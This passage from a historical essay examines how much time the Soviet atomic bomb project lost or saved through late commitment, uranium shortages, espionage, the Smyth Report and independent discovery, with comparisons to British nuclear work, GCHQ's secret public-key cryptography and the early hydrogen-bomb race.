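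Purity mattered because some elements, especially boron, absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction even in tiny amounts. In November 1946, a month before the first reactor was due to start, the uranium from Plant 12 contained nearly a hundred times too much boron. The boron appeared to come from a batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. Riehl's explanation was that Auer had kept its uranium oxide in a shed that once held boric acid, and that Soviet officers had scraped up dirt from the floor along with the last of the oxide.

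After the 1949 test, the Soviet government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour. The plant's director was the only other person there to receive it. The government did not usually give such honours to foreigners as a courtesy.

About 300 German specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948, but most of the famous ones did little to speed up the first bomb. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Manfred von Ardenne, an inventor with his own laboratory in Berlin, worked mainly on enriching uranium, but the first bomb used plutonium. The chemist Max Vollmer designed a heavy-water plant that started up in 1952 and never worked properly. Accounts differ on whether Germans helped to rescue the failing enrichment plant. Shamberg writes that they looked round it in astonishment and left without a solution, while Oleynikov credits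 one of them, Peter Thiessen, with helping to devise a treatment that protected its pipes from corrosion. Any help they gave there went towards the uranium bomb of 1951.

The Germans had no part in designing the bomb itself. Soviet physicists were copying an American design that their spies had obtained.

### Waiting for plutonium

Kurchatov started the experimental reactor, F-1, on 25 December 1946, with 45 tonnes of uranium and about 400 tonnes of graphite. It showed that the method worked and gave the engineers data for a much larger reactor, which they had begun designing nine months earlier.

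The larger one, reactor A in the Urals, started in June 1948 but, according to the Nuclear Museum, did not run satisfactorily until that autumn. After several breakdowns, the engineers shut it down for major repairs from January to late March 1949. In *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, a review of a Russian history of the programme, Holloway (2004) stresses that the hurry damaged the environment and that the project neglected its workers' health and safety.

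The plutonium separation plant delivered its first product in February 1949. In April, metallurgists made an 8.7-gram piece of plutonium metal. The two hemispheres for the bomb were ready in early August, and the test took place on 29 August.

The bomb's designers were late as well. Stalin's government had told them in 1946 to produce experimental models by September 1947, and later moved the deadline to March 1949. But they had solved all their design problems by January 1949, some seven months before the plutonium parts existed. If they had met the first deadline, their bomb would have waited almost two years for its plutonium. In a large project, the *critical path* is the chain of tasks that fixes the finishing date, so that time saved on any other task does not bring the date forward. Here it ran from the ore through the metal and the reactor to the plutonium. (The designers did use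 the extra months for testing, and they might have needed some of them anyway.)

### Starting dates and speed

The American and Soviet projects look surprisingly similar when their stages are set side by side.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 18 December 1941 | 20 August 1945 | 44 |
| First working reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 49 |
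| First test explosion | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 49 |

The United States took 43 months from full commitment to test, and the Soviet Union took 48. The later Soviet start therefore accounts for 44 months of the 49-month gap between the tests, and slower work for only five. The Soviet project lost those five months before its first reactor, while it was collecting and purifying uranium. From first reactor to test, both countries took about 32 months. The American work was harder, though, because the Americans had to invent the bomb while also building a uranium enrichment industry, whereas the Soviet designers knew from the start that their copy should work.

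The American starting date is open to argument. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, describes a meeting on 18 December 1941 that discussed a new policy of "all-out effort". A year later, in *Present Status and Future Program* (1942), Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, asked for at least $315 million to continue the project. If the American project is dated from Bush's request, it needed only 31 months, and the gap arose because the Soviet project started 32 months later and took 17 months longer. Slower work would be the main cause if the Soviet project were dated from February 1943, but that would treat a laboratory with a few dozen scientists as a full commitment.

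An earlier decree would not have brought the Soviet test forward by an equal amount of time. If Stalin had ordered a crash programme in early 1943, Kurchatov would have had more people and better equipment, but the German uranium and the mines of Eastern Europe were out of reach until 1945. He would have had to rely on Central Asian ore. Stalin was willing to divert cement from civilians to the bomb, but mining this ore much faster in 1943 would have meant taking workers and machinery from the war against Germany, at the expense of tank production.

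## How much time atomic espionage saved

By June 1945 the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, almost a year before it set up a laboratory to build its own. The first Soviet bomb copied that design. The Soviet designers finished before the plutonium was ready, so some of the time they saved by copying did not produce a bomb any sooner. This weakens the conclusion many Americans drew when they learned of the theft in 1950, that spies had given Stalin the bomb years early.

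### The spies and their material

The table lists the main known espionage sources. It draws mostly on *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), an interview with a historian of Soviet espionage, and *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951), a study by the staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the American programme.

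| Source | Position | When | What he passed or had access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Secretary to the minister supervising British atomic research | Autumn 1941 | A British report that a uranium bomb was feasible |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British project, in New York from about the start of 1944 and at Los Alamos from August 1944 to June 1946 | Wartime Britain to at least 1948 | Uranium separation and the plutonium bomb |
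| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | From October 1944 | The plutonium bomb |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Late 1944 to 1946 | Sketches and descriptions of bomb parts |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician at Los Alamos | December 1944 to 1946 | Unknown; he worked on firing electronics |
| Allan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | 1945 | A general report and samples of uranium |
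| Russell McNutt | Engineer with the firm designing a separation plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | From 1944 | Plans for the plant |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician at Oak Ridge and in Ohio | Until 1946 | Production sites; few details have come out |

Fuchs, a German Communist who had fled to Britain, was by far the most valuable of these men. He was one of only three Britons with full access to the New York research on separating uranium. He then went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, where, according to the committee's staff, nobody withheld anything from him.

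The other Los Alamos sources were useful partly as a check on Fuchs. As Haynes points out, an intelligence service with a single source can't tell whether he is exaggerating or passing on lies. Moscow had a senior scientist, a junior scientist and a machinist all describing the same bomb. The material from Greenglass, the machinist, seems to have disappointed his handlers. After a courier collected papers from both Greenglass and Fuchs on one trip, the courier's Soviet superior sent him back to Fuchs and told him that Greenglass was not worth a second visit.

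Seborer's name became public only when Klehr and Haynes (2019) identified him from FBI files in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. A Communist lawyer had written a note telling an FBI informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the note. The New York Times suggested in January 2020 that Seborer had probably known more than the other three Los Alamos spies, but Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, finds no evidence for that. Seborer was a low-ranking technician, and under the laboratory's rules such staff received only the information their own jobs required. The lawyer's claim is also weak evidence, since no single formula would have been enough to make a bomb.

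### What Moscow did with the reports

The British report of 1941 led to no action for about a year. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Beria, who ran foreign intelligence as well as the secret police, suspected the report was a trap. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway says Kurchatov first saw the report in October or November 1942 and judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. By mid-1943 Kurchatov was telling the government how valuable he found 237 intelligence documents on making plutonium and enriched uranium. In a letter that the Wilson Center Digital Archive has published in translation, he also cited the "colossal development of this work abroad" and pleaded with Beria for more support, but he got a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

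Soviet spies reported on the Western atomic projects almost from the beginning. Their most valuable use was probably to prompt an early Soviet crash programme, but the Soviet Union started late, and that delay accounts for most of the gap between the first American and Soviet tests. Even with uranium so scarce, an earlier crash programme would probably have recovered some of that time.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. He proposed promising lines of research, which earned him a reputation for extraordinary scientific intuition. Some of his colleagues believed that another secret group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov's colleagues could not cite the stolen results, so they had to derive them again. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, saw some of the intelligence, but his team still checked everything because it could not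 be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, according to The New York Review of Books.

Checking the stolen information used up part of the time that the theft had saved, but checking a right answer was still quicker than looking for one among many wrong ones. Kurchatov wrote that espionage made it possible "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem".

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. Participants later argued about who deserved the credit. Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that Soviet intelligence, and not Soviet physicists, was responsible for the first bomb. Yet Khariton also wrote that the whole Soviet people should be "deeply grateful" to Fuchs. At a 1996 reunion of the project's veterans, speakers repeatedly said that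 they had worked without foreign intelligence. Reed and Kramish (1996), in *Trinity at Dubna*, question how the speakers would know, since only one or two people at a time received the intelligence.

### Estimates from one year to ten

The early estimates came from Americans who knew what Fuchs had seen but knew very little about the Soviet project. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), his reasons were that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it".

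The congressional study of April 1951 put the saving at 18 months "as a minimum". Its main argument was that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would be at least 18 months further on. The comparison is reasonable, but the study does not explain how it reached 18 months or which American tasks would have gone faster. Its total also includes Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, although nobody had shown that he spied before he fled. It leaves out Hall, whose role became public only in 1995.

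The same study quotes William Laurence, the science reporter of The New York Times. Fuchs's former associates at Los Alamos told Laurence that the spying had saved the Soviet Union at least a year, but he thought it had saved at least three years and possibly ten. He gave no calculation, and Fuchs's associates were in a better position to judge.

Holloway had far better evidence, including interviews with the Soviet designers. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) reports his book's judgement that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Counting from August 1949, that is a saving of 16 to 40 months. He thought the saving was limited because Soviet physicists had already gone a long way in 1939–41 towards working out the conditions for an explosive chain reaction, which also explains why they could make such good use of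 the stolen material.

Haynes gives no number, but says espionage let the Soviet Union build its bomb in "a fraction of the time" the Americans had needed, and with a fraction of the manpower. This misdescribes what happened, since the Soviet project took five months longer than the American one. Holloway gives official figures of more than 600,000 people working on the Soviet project in 1951, mining included, while about 200,000 took part in the wartime American, British and Canadian effort. The Soviet Union may well have needed more time and people without its spies, but these totals don't show that.

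In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, tells a reader of his blog that he doubts anyone can put a number on the time espionage saved, because the Soviet scientists "re-did all of the work independently as well". He adds that most of the work of making a nuclear weapon is producing the material for it.

### Why a faster design may save nothing

A simple calculation makes Wellerstein's second point exact. A bomb needs a finished design, which takes time D, and enough plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes time M. If the two tasks run in parallel, the total time is the larger of D and M.

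Suppose, with invented figures, that producing the fissile material takes 48 months. The designers, working at the same time, would need 54 months on their own but only 40 with a stolen design. The theft shortens the design work by 14 months but the whole project by only six, from 54 months to 48, because the material still takes 48 months. If the designers had needed 48 months or less on their own, the theft would not have shortened the project.

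The date of the actual Soviet test in 1949 depended on when plutonium became available. We can't observe how long Soviet designers would have taken unaided, but Los Alamos offers a rough guide. It needed about 27 months from its opening in the spring of 1943 to the test of July 1945. The Soviet weapons laboratory dates from the spring of 1946, so the table counts from April of that year. It assumes that the plutonium would have arrived when it did.

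| Unaided Soviet design time | Design ready | Delay to the first test |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Los Alamos (27 months) | July 1948 | None |
| 1.5 times as long (about 40 months) | August 1949 | None |
| Twice as long (54 months) | October 1950 | 14 months |
| Three times as long (81 months) | January 1953 | 41 months |

Dean's estimate of one to two years therefore implies that the Soviet designers would have needed roughly twice as long as Los Alamos. That is believable, partly because Los Alamos had an exceptional staff. Fuchs also told the Soviet designers about a property of plutonium that rules out the simplest kind of bomb. According to Holloway, this was completely new to them because they had no plutonium to study. Los Alamos discovered the problem in 1944 and had to reorganise its work around a harder design. Without Fuchs's warning, the Soviet team might have spent its first year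 or two on a bomb that could not work. Laurence's figure of ten years, by contrast, implies that the team would have needed about six times as long as Los Alamos.

### Whether stolen information also sped up the plutonium

So far the calculation has held M fixed, but the spies also passed on information about reactors and separation plants. Suppose that the material would have taken 60 months without their help and 48 with it, while the design times stay at 54 and 40. Stealing only the design saves nothing, because the material still takes 60 months. Stealing only the production information saves six months, because the design still takes 54. Stealing both saves 12 months, which is more than the sum of the separate savings. The design therefore saves six months if the production information is also stolen, and none otherwise.

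Some evidence suggests that espionage saved the Soviet program time. Reed and Kramish report that Soviet intelligence delivered detailed information on plutonium in early 1943, and that plutonium soon became the preferred route to a bomb. They also mention a warning that a running reactor produces xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Xenon shut down the first large American production reactor soon after it started in 1944, and its operators got it running again by loading more uranium into spare channels. Kurchatov, who led the Soviet program, knew of the problem in advance, and his production reactor started with enough margin to overcome it. A reactor without that margin might have delayed him by months.

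But much of the work depended on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people and organisations have but documents do not convey. Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, said at the 1996 reunion that the Soviet Union had contacts inside the American production sites. Even so, the practical details of processing spent fuel and working the metal were virtually impossible to steal. Soviet chemists had devised a process that was supposed to make plutonium a million times purer. In the plant, it made the plutonium only 860 times purer, and they had to redevelop the whole system. A chemist who worked there recalled that only 40 per cent of the plutonium metal survived fabrication into parts.

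Enriched uranium provides a useful test. Spies covered its production particularly well: Fuchs had worked on the theory of the separation plant, McNutt on its design, and Koval had been at Oak Ridge. If stolen plans were enough, this should have been the quick route to a bomb. Instead, because of the separation plant's failures, it took two years longer than the plutonium route. Holloway thinks that the first Soviet bomb would have used enriched uranium if the plant had worked sooner. (The record on this is still growing. TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025) describes a newly released 14-page memorandum by Kurchatov on the choice of enrichment methods.)

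Espionage probably shortened M by some months, mostly by helping the project avoid mistakes. It is hard to believe that it saved several years, because the spies could not supply uranium ore, and much of the delay in producing plutonium came from problems in Soviet plants that no American document could have fixed.

### Britain's bomb and the second Soviet design

Britain had better access to the American design than any spy could have given it. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos throughout the last part of the war, and one of them, William Penney, went on to lead the British bomb project. Fuchs himself headed theoretical physics at Britain's main atomic laboratory until his arrest in early 1950. The government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one on 3 October 1952. That took 69 months, compared with 48 for the Soviet project.

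Britain's first production reactor started in October 1950, more than two years after the Soviet one, so British scientists who had helped design the American bomb still had to wait for plutonium. The comparison is imperfect because Britain put far fewer people on the task and the United States had largely stopped sharing atomic information in 1946. It is good evidence that knowing the design is not enough to build a bomb quickly, but it does not show how long a country without that knowledge would have taken.

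The second Soviet bomb is better evidence on that question. Soviet designers disliked relying on a stolen design, and after the copy worked they turned to one of their own, which they tested on 24 September 1951. Reed and Kramish write that it was considerably smaller and lighter than the first and had twice the explosive force.

The Soviet Union tested its own design in 1951, 25 months after its first test, which used the American design. If it would have tested its own design on the same day without copying the American one, the theft saved 25 months, just above the top of Dean's range. The real saving could be smaller, because the designers were aiming for a better bomb than the American one and could have started on their own design in 1946 if they hadn't had a copy to build first. It could also be larger, because they learned a great deal from building and testing the copy, including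 things that Fuchs had told them. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger. A saving of between a few months and two years fits the evidence best, though Holloway's upper figure of 40 months remains possible.

Espionage seems to have saved even less time if the milestone is a stock of weapons. In March 1949 Stalin ordered a factory that could make 20 bombs a year, but it was not finished until December 1951. Its first three bombs were copies of the American design and already obsolete, because the better Soviet bomb had passed its test that September.

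## What the follower could learn from public information

The Soviet Union could learn about the American bomb from public information as well as from spies and test fallout. On 6 August 1945 the United States showed the world that an atomic bomb could work. Six days later it published a book about the project that told readers which approaches had worked. Scientists in both countries could also read the same journals.

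### Proof that it could be done

In June 1945, before the first test, a committee of project scientists under the physicist James Franck sent the Secretary of War a memorandum now known as the Franck Report (1945). They argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power since 1940. They expected an arms race to begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", which was one of their reasons for not using the bomb on Japan straight away. Without a demonstration, other countries would join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork". The committee acknowledged that other governments might already know, which would weaken this argument.

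Time's *International Heads Up* quotes a group calling itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, which said after Hiroshima that the greatest secret about the atomic bomb had been "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully". The group expected other countries to have bombs in two to five years.

Soviet politicians needed proof that a bomb would work more than the scientists did. Kurchatov already thought a bomb feasible, but Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The bombing therefore seems to have shortened the Soviet project mainly by releasing money and labour. But nobody can tell how much of Stalin's decision came from learning that the bomb worked and how much from seeing what one bomb could do to a city.

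### Groves's reply

General Groves accepted part of the scientists' argument. On 28 and 29 November 1945 he told the U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that other nations could match American basic science in about two years with a serious effort, and that the choice of route mattered less now that people knew the project had succeeded. But he thought a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years to produce a bomb, more likely 20. He thought a country with open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland's precision manufacturers would still need five to seven years.

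His reason was that making the material had been "the hard job", much harder than designing the bomb. The parts of one uranium separation plant had worked when engineers tested them separately, but it took many months to get the whole process working. The separation work had been "on the brink of failure" for long periods, and had sometimes failed.

Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked how long Groves would need if he had to start again with only his experience and knowledge. Groves answered about two years; the project had taken almost three. By this estimate, complete knowledge would have saved only a third of the time, even for people who had done the job before and had the support of American industry. The committee's chairman then suggested that building only the best process would be faster still. Groves said it would be slower, perhaps three or four years in total, and declined to explain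 why in public. The likely explanation is that the separation plants had worked in series, each passing partly enriched uranium to the next, so no single plant had done all the enrichment.

| Forecast | Time until another country has a bomb |
|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | 3–4 years after the first demonstration |
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago, autumn 1945 | 2–5 years |
| Groves, November 1945, for a country working in secret | 15–20 years |
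| Groves, November 1945, for a country with open foreign help | 5–7 years |
| Actual Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years after Hiroshima |

The scientists were right about the date, and Groves was badly wrong. He was right about which part of the work was hard, since the Soviet project spent most of its four years getting uranium and turning it into plutonium. But he underestimated what the Soviet state could build and how much help it had from captured German uranium and stolen American documents. He also told the senators that forced labour was no use for anything beyond "plain physical labor like shoveling dirt", but the Soviet project needed a great deal of that kind of labour and had thousands of prisoners to do it.

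The two sides also disagreed about what secrecy was for. Wellerstein points out that the scientists were attacking the idea of a permanent monopoly, which was hopeless because physicists in every country can study the same nature. Better-informed generals such as Groves wanted secrecy only to make rivals spend more and take longer, which might discourage some of them and would delay the rest. By that standard, a four-year monopoly was a partial success. Groves also warned the senators that if the United States published everything and a rival published nothing, the rival would eventually pull ahead, because it would have its own discoveries as well as the American ones.

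### The Smyth Report

Groves nevertheless commissioned a public history of the project. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the bomb, began it in 1944, and the War Department released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), usually called the Smyth Report, was on the New York Times bestseller list for three months.

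Smyth wanted his report to give citizens enough knowledge to make decisions about the new weapon, while Groves wanted it to set a limit on what people could say. Anyone could discuss what was in the report, but Groves's foreword threatened anyone who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act. According to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), Groves also asked Smyth to name more people, because he feared that scientists who felt overlooked might give away secrets while claiming credit. James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, was alarmed when he first read the manuscript but came to agree that such a report might help protect the essential facts.

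The editors' written criteria required information to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest, and also to be fairly harmless. Information counted as harmless enough if competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what they knew plus the fact that the project had succeeded. It also counted if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if fifteen people in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. The editors had therefore accepted the feasibility argument in advance, since they treated anything scientists could deduce from Hiroshima as no longer secret.

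They cut the work on designing the weapon, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry, and kept the basic nuclear physics. Wellerstein notes that the final text has only two paragraphs on Hanford, the site of the plutonium reactors, which had taken a fifth of the project's resources. The cuts removed much of what a follower would find hardest. The remaining text was still useful because it covered plutonium and the main methods of separating uranium, so readers knew which approaches the Americans had thought worth building. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French nuclear programme, called the details invaluable. He said that in research over a wide field, nothing matters more than "knowing in advance which lines of approach can or cannot lead to success".

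Soviet translators had a Russian text of Smyth's book in type by mid-November 1945, and a railway publishing house in Moscow issued it in January 1946 as *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (1946). The publisher printed about 30,000 copies. Many went to scientists and engineers on the bomb project, who consulted the book when they ran into difficulties. One copy reached a labour camp, where the future novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had it for two nights. He later lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison.

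The translators were also careful. The first American printing said that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. This was the xenon problem that Soviet spies also reported. Someone removed the sentence before the Princeton edition appeared in September. The Russian translation mostly follows the Princeton edition but includes the missing sentence, so the translators had evidently compared the two versions. If so, the deletion drew their attention to the problem it was meant to hide.

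It is much harder to say how much time the book saved. Historians can show that Soviet engineers translated, printed and used it, but not when those engineers would have solved the same problems without it. They can also rarely separate its effect from that of espionage. For example, either source could have warned the reactor's designers about xenon.

The Smyth Report can't have told Kurchatov much, because he had the stolen reports. But he had to hide those from most of his colleagues, while thousands of engineers could study the Smyth Report and quote it to each other. That must have made the project easier to run. It probably brought the first test forward by a few months at most, because the date depended on plutonium and the editors had cut most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security"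 in 1947. His complaint applies more to countries that had no spies at Los Alamos.

### Open science and the Nth Country Experiment

Before the war, physicists published their work on fission in journals that their colleagues abroad could read. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the American papers had stopped and correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, although according to The New York Review of Books it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

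The open literature grew again after 1945, and by the early 1960s American officials were worried about how many countries might use it. Four countries had tested a bomb by the spring of 1964, and China was about to become the fifth, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) recounts. That spring, the Livermore laboratory in California began a secret study, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a few capable physicists with no access to secret information could produce a credible nuclear weapon design.

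The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the study, describes a very small team. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory planned for one year, but the study lasted about three, until the spring of 1967, and took roughly three person-years of work. The study concluded that the team had succeeded and that a government with limited resources could do the same.

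This is good evidence that designing a bomb was not much of a barrier by the 1960s, but weaker evidence about the Soviet Union in 1946. The three men pointed out that, unlike wartime Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and could use two decades of research published since the war. The laboratory had also chosen them carefully. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it.

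They had also produced only a document. To build the weapon, a country would still need plutonium, which the study identified as the major expense. The study put the cost of the production facilities at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The country would also need people with the tacit knowledge to make the parts and judge whether they were good enough. Frank thought that even stolen official blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that real understanding was much harder to pass on.

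### A secret that needed no factory

Public-key cryptography is an example of a technology that a follower could discover without building anything. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key by some safe means, such as a courier. In a secret 1970 report, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed that they might not need to. Two colleagues, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson, found practical methods over the next four years. Academics in the United States, who knew nothing of this work, then discovered the same idea and methods and published them.

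| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Gap in years (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages without a key shared in advance | Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 |
| Encryption based on multiplying large prime numbers | Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977–78 | 4–5 |
| Agreeing on a secret key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 |

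Williamson's discovery is simple enough to show with small numbers. Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, and sends back the remainder, 5. Alice raises 5 to the power of her secret 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bob raises 8 to the power of his secret 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the secret number 4, and an eavesdropper has seen only 11, 2, 8 and 5. The eavesdropper could find the secrets here by trial and error, but no computer of the 1970s could have done so with numbers hundreds of digits long.

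GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography classified until 1997, more than twenty years after academics had caught up. There is little public sign that Britain gained from being first. The calculations were demanding for the computers of the time. And unlike a bomb, which is most useful to a country when nobody else has one, a method of communication is worth most when many people use it, which is difficult to arrange while it is secret. The published versions, which GCHQ's work did not influence, went on to protect commerce on the internet.

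A follower that obtains a bomb design may save no time, because it still has to wait for the fissile material. Cryptography needs no such material, so publication saves a follower nearly all the work. A reader of the Smyth Report still needed mines, reactors and several years, but a competent programmer could start using Diffie and Hellman's method within days of reading their paper. Many more people could also make a cryptographic discovery on their own, since the work requires no government or budget, and the leader cannot slow them down by buying up a raw material such as uranium ore.

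On the other hand, an idea is easier to hide. It needs no test explosion or large plant that others could detect, so the American researchers had no hint that anyone had succeeded before them. The British lead ended because the Americans happened to have the same idea. Historians know about it only because GCHQ eventually released the papers, and an agency would have much less reason to release papers on a discovery that nobody else had made. The known cases may therefore understate how long secret leads in ideas usually last.

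## The hydrogen bomb and the part played by independent discovery

The hydrogen bomb required both a secret idea and an industry to carry it out. The United States had the idea first and showed that it worked on 1 November 1952, when it tested a device called Mike on a Pacific atoll. The American lead lasted nine months if the Soviet device tested on 12 August 1953 counts as a hydrogen bomb, or almost 37 months if the first to count was the one tested on 22 November 1955, the date Bostrom uses.

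### Two Soviet tests

Mike had two stages. A fission bomb at one end of a heavy case compressed and ignited a separate container of fusion fuel at the other. The fuel was deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and keeping it liquid took so much refrigeration equipment that the apparatus weighed about 80 tons. It exploded with the force of more than ten million tons of TNT, but nobody could have used it as a weapon.

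The Soviet device of August 1953 had only one stage. Its designers nicknamed it the Sloika, after a layered pastry, because it surrounded a fission core with layers of fusion fuel and uranium. Ordinary explosives compressed all of it. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its yield at 400,000 tons of TNT, twenty times that of the Nagasaki bomb but only about a twenty-fifth of Mike's. The device was roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb, so an aircraft could have dropped it.

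The two designs differ most in how far they can be scaled up. Ordinary explosives are too weak to compress a much larger layered device, but a fission bomb can compress a great deal of fuel. Soviet designers did plan a layered bomb with a yield of more than a million tons of TNT, but by the middle of 1954 they could see it would be extremely expensive. They abandoned it after their first two-stage bomb worked in November 1955. Wellerstein (2014) points out in *Sakharov's turning point* that a bomber dropped this two-stage bomb, and that its designers had deliberately reduced its yield to half of the planned three million tons.

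A two-stage design is a better criterion for a true fusion bomb than Bostrom's rule that most of the power must come from fusion. The layered device got about 20 per cent of its energy from fusion and the rest from fission, but according to Wellerstein and Geist so did Mike. Taken literally, Bostrom's rule would exclude Mike, the American device from which the gap is measured. Using the two-stage criterion leaves the gap unchanged.

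As with the ICBM, a different milestone can also change the leader.

| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | Leader and gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large fusion device of any design | November 1952 | August 1953 | United States, 9 |
| First two-stage device | November 1952 | November 1955 | United States, 37 |
| First fusion device in the form of a usable weapon | March 1954 | August 1953 | Soviet Union, 6.5 |
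| First two-stage device in the form of a usable weapon | March 1954 | November 1955 | United States, 21 |
| First fusion bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | Soviet Union, 6 |

The American date of March 1954 refers to the Bravo test. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021), the device was a compact, weaponized version of Mike and exploded with a force of 15 million tons.

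The Soviet lead of six and a half months in usable weapons gave Moscow little that Washington lacked. Two weeks after Mike, an American aircraft had dropped a pure fission bomb with a yield of about 500,000 tons of TNT, more than that of the Soviet layered device and just as capable of destroying a city. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the Soviet two-stage bomb and later wrote its history from the archives, notes that the Soviet Union developed a similar fission bomb but never tested it (Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*).

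### Why Americans cared which test counted

After the Soviet fission test of 1949, American scientists and officials argued bitterly over whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea since 1942, favored it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired an advisory committee that unanimously opposed it. President Truman ordered the work to continue on 31 January 1950.

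The Soviet test in 1953 therefore bore on who had been right. If the Soviet Union was only nine months behind, or even ahead with a usable weapon, Teller could say that Oppenheimer and his allies had squandered an American lead. If the Soviet Union merely had a large atomic bomb, their caution had done little harm. The Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, encouraged the more alarming reading four days before the test, when he told the Supreme Soviet that the Americans were no longer the only ones making hydrogen bombs.

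Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, chaired the panel that analysed the fallout. In September 1953 the panel concluded that the Soviet device did not use the American two-stage design, and Bethe later called it "a big boosted fission weapon". He was right about the design, and Soviet designers privately described it similarly. But he had sided against Teller in a secret dispute the year before, and whether to call the device a hydrogen bomb was partly a choice of words. J. Carson Mark, another American weapons designer, was willing to call it one ("Well, why not?") because fusion had helped it reach a yield of 400,000 tons.

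### A dead end in both countries

Until 1950, American work centred on a design that physicists later called the Classical Super. Teller wanted to set off a fission bomb at one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, so that fusion would start there and spread along it. The design was attractive because a longer cylinder would give a bigger explosion, apparently without limit.

*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a secret history that Bethe wrote in May 1952 to describe how this design failed. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that igniting the cylinder would take far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed. Tritium has to come from reactors, and a reactor that makes one kilogram of it could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and the physicist Enrico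 Fermi then found that even after ignition the fuel would probably lose heat faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. Bethe wrote that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He also thought that physicists could have done these calculations before Truman's decision.

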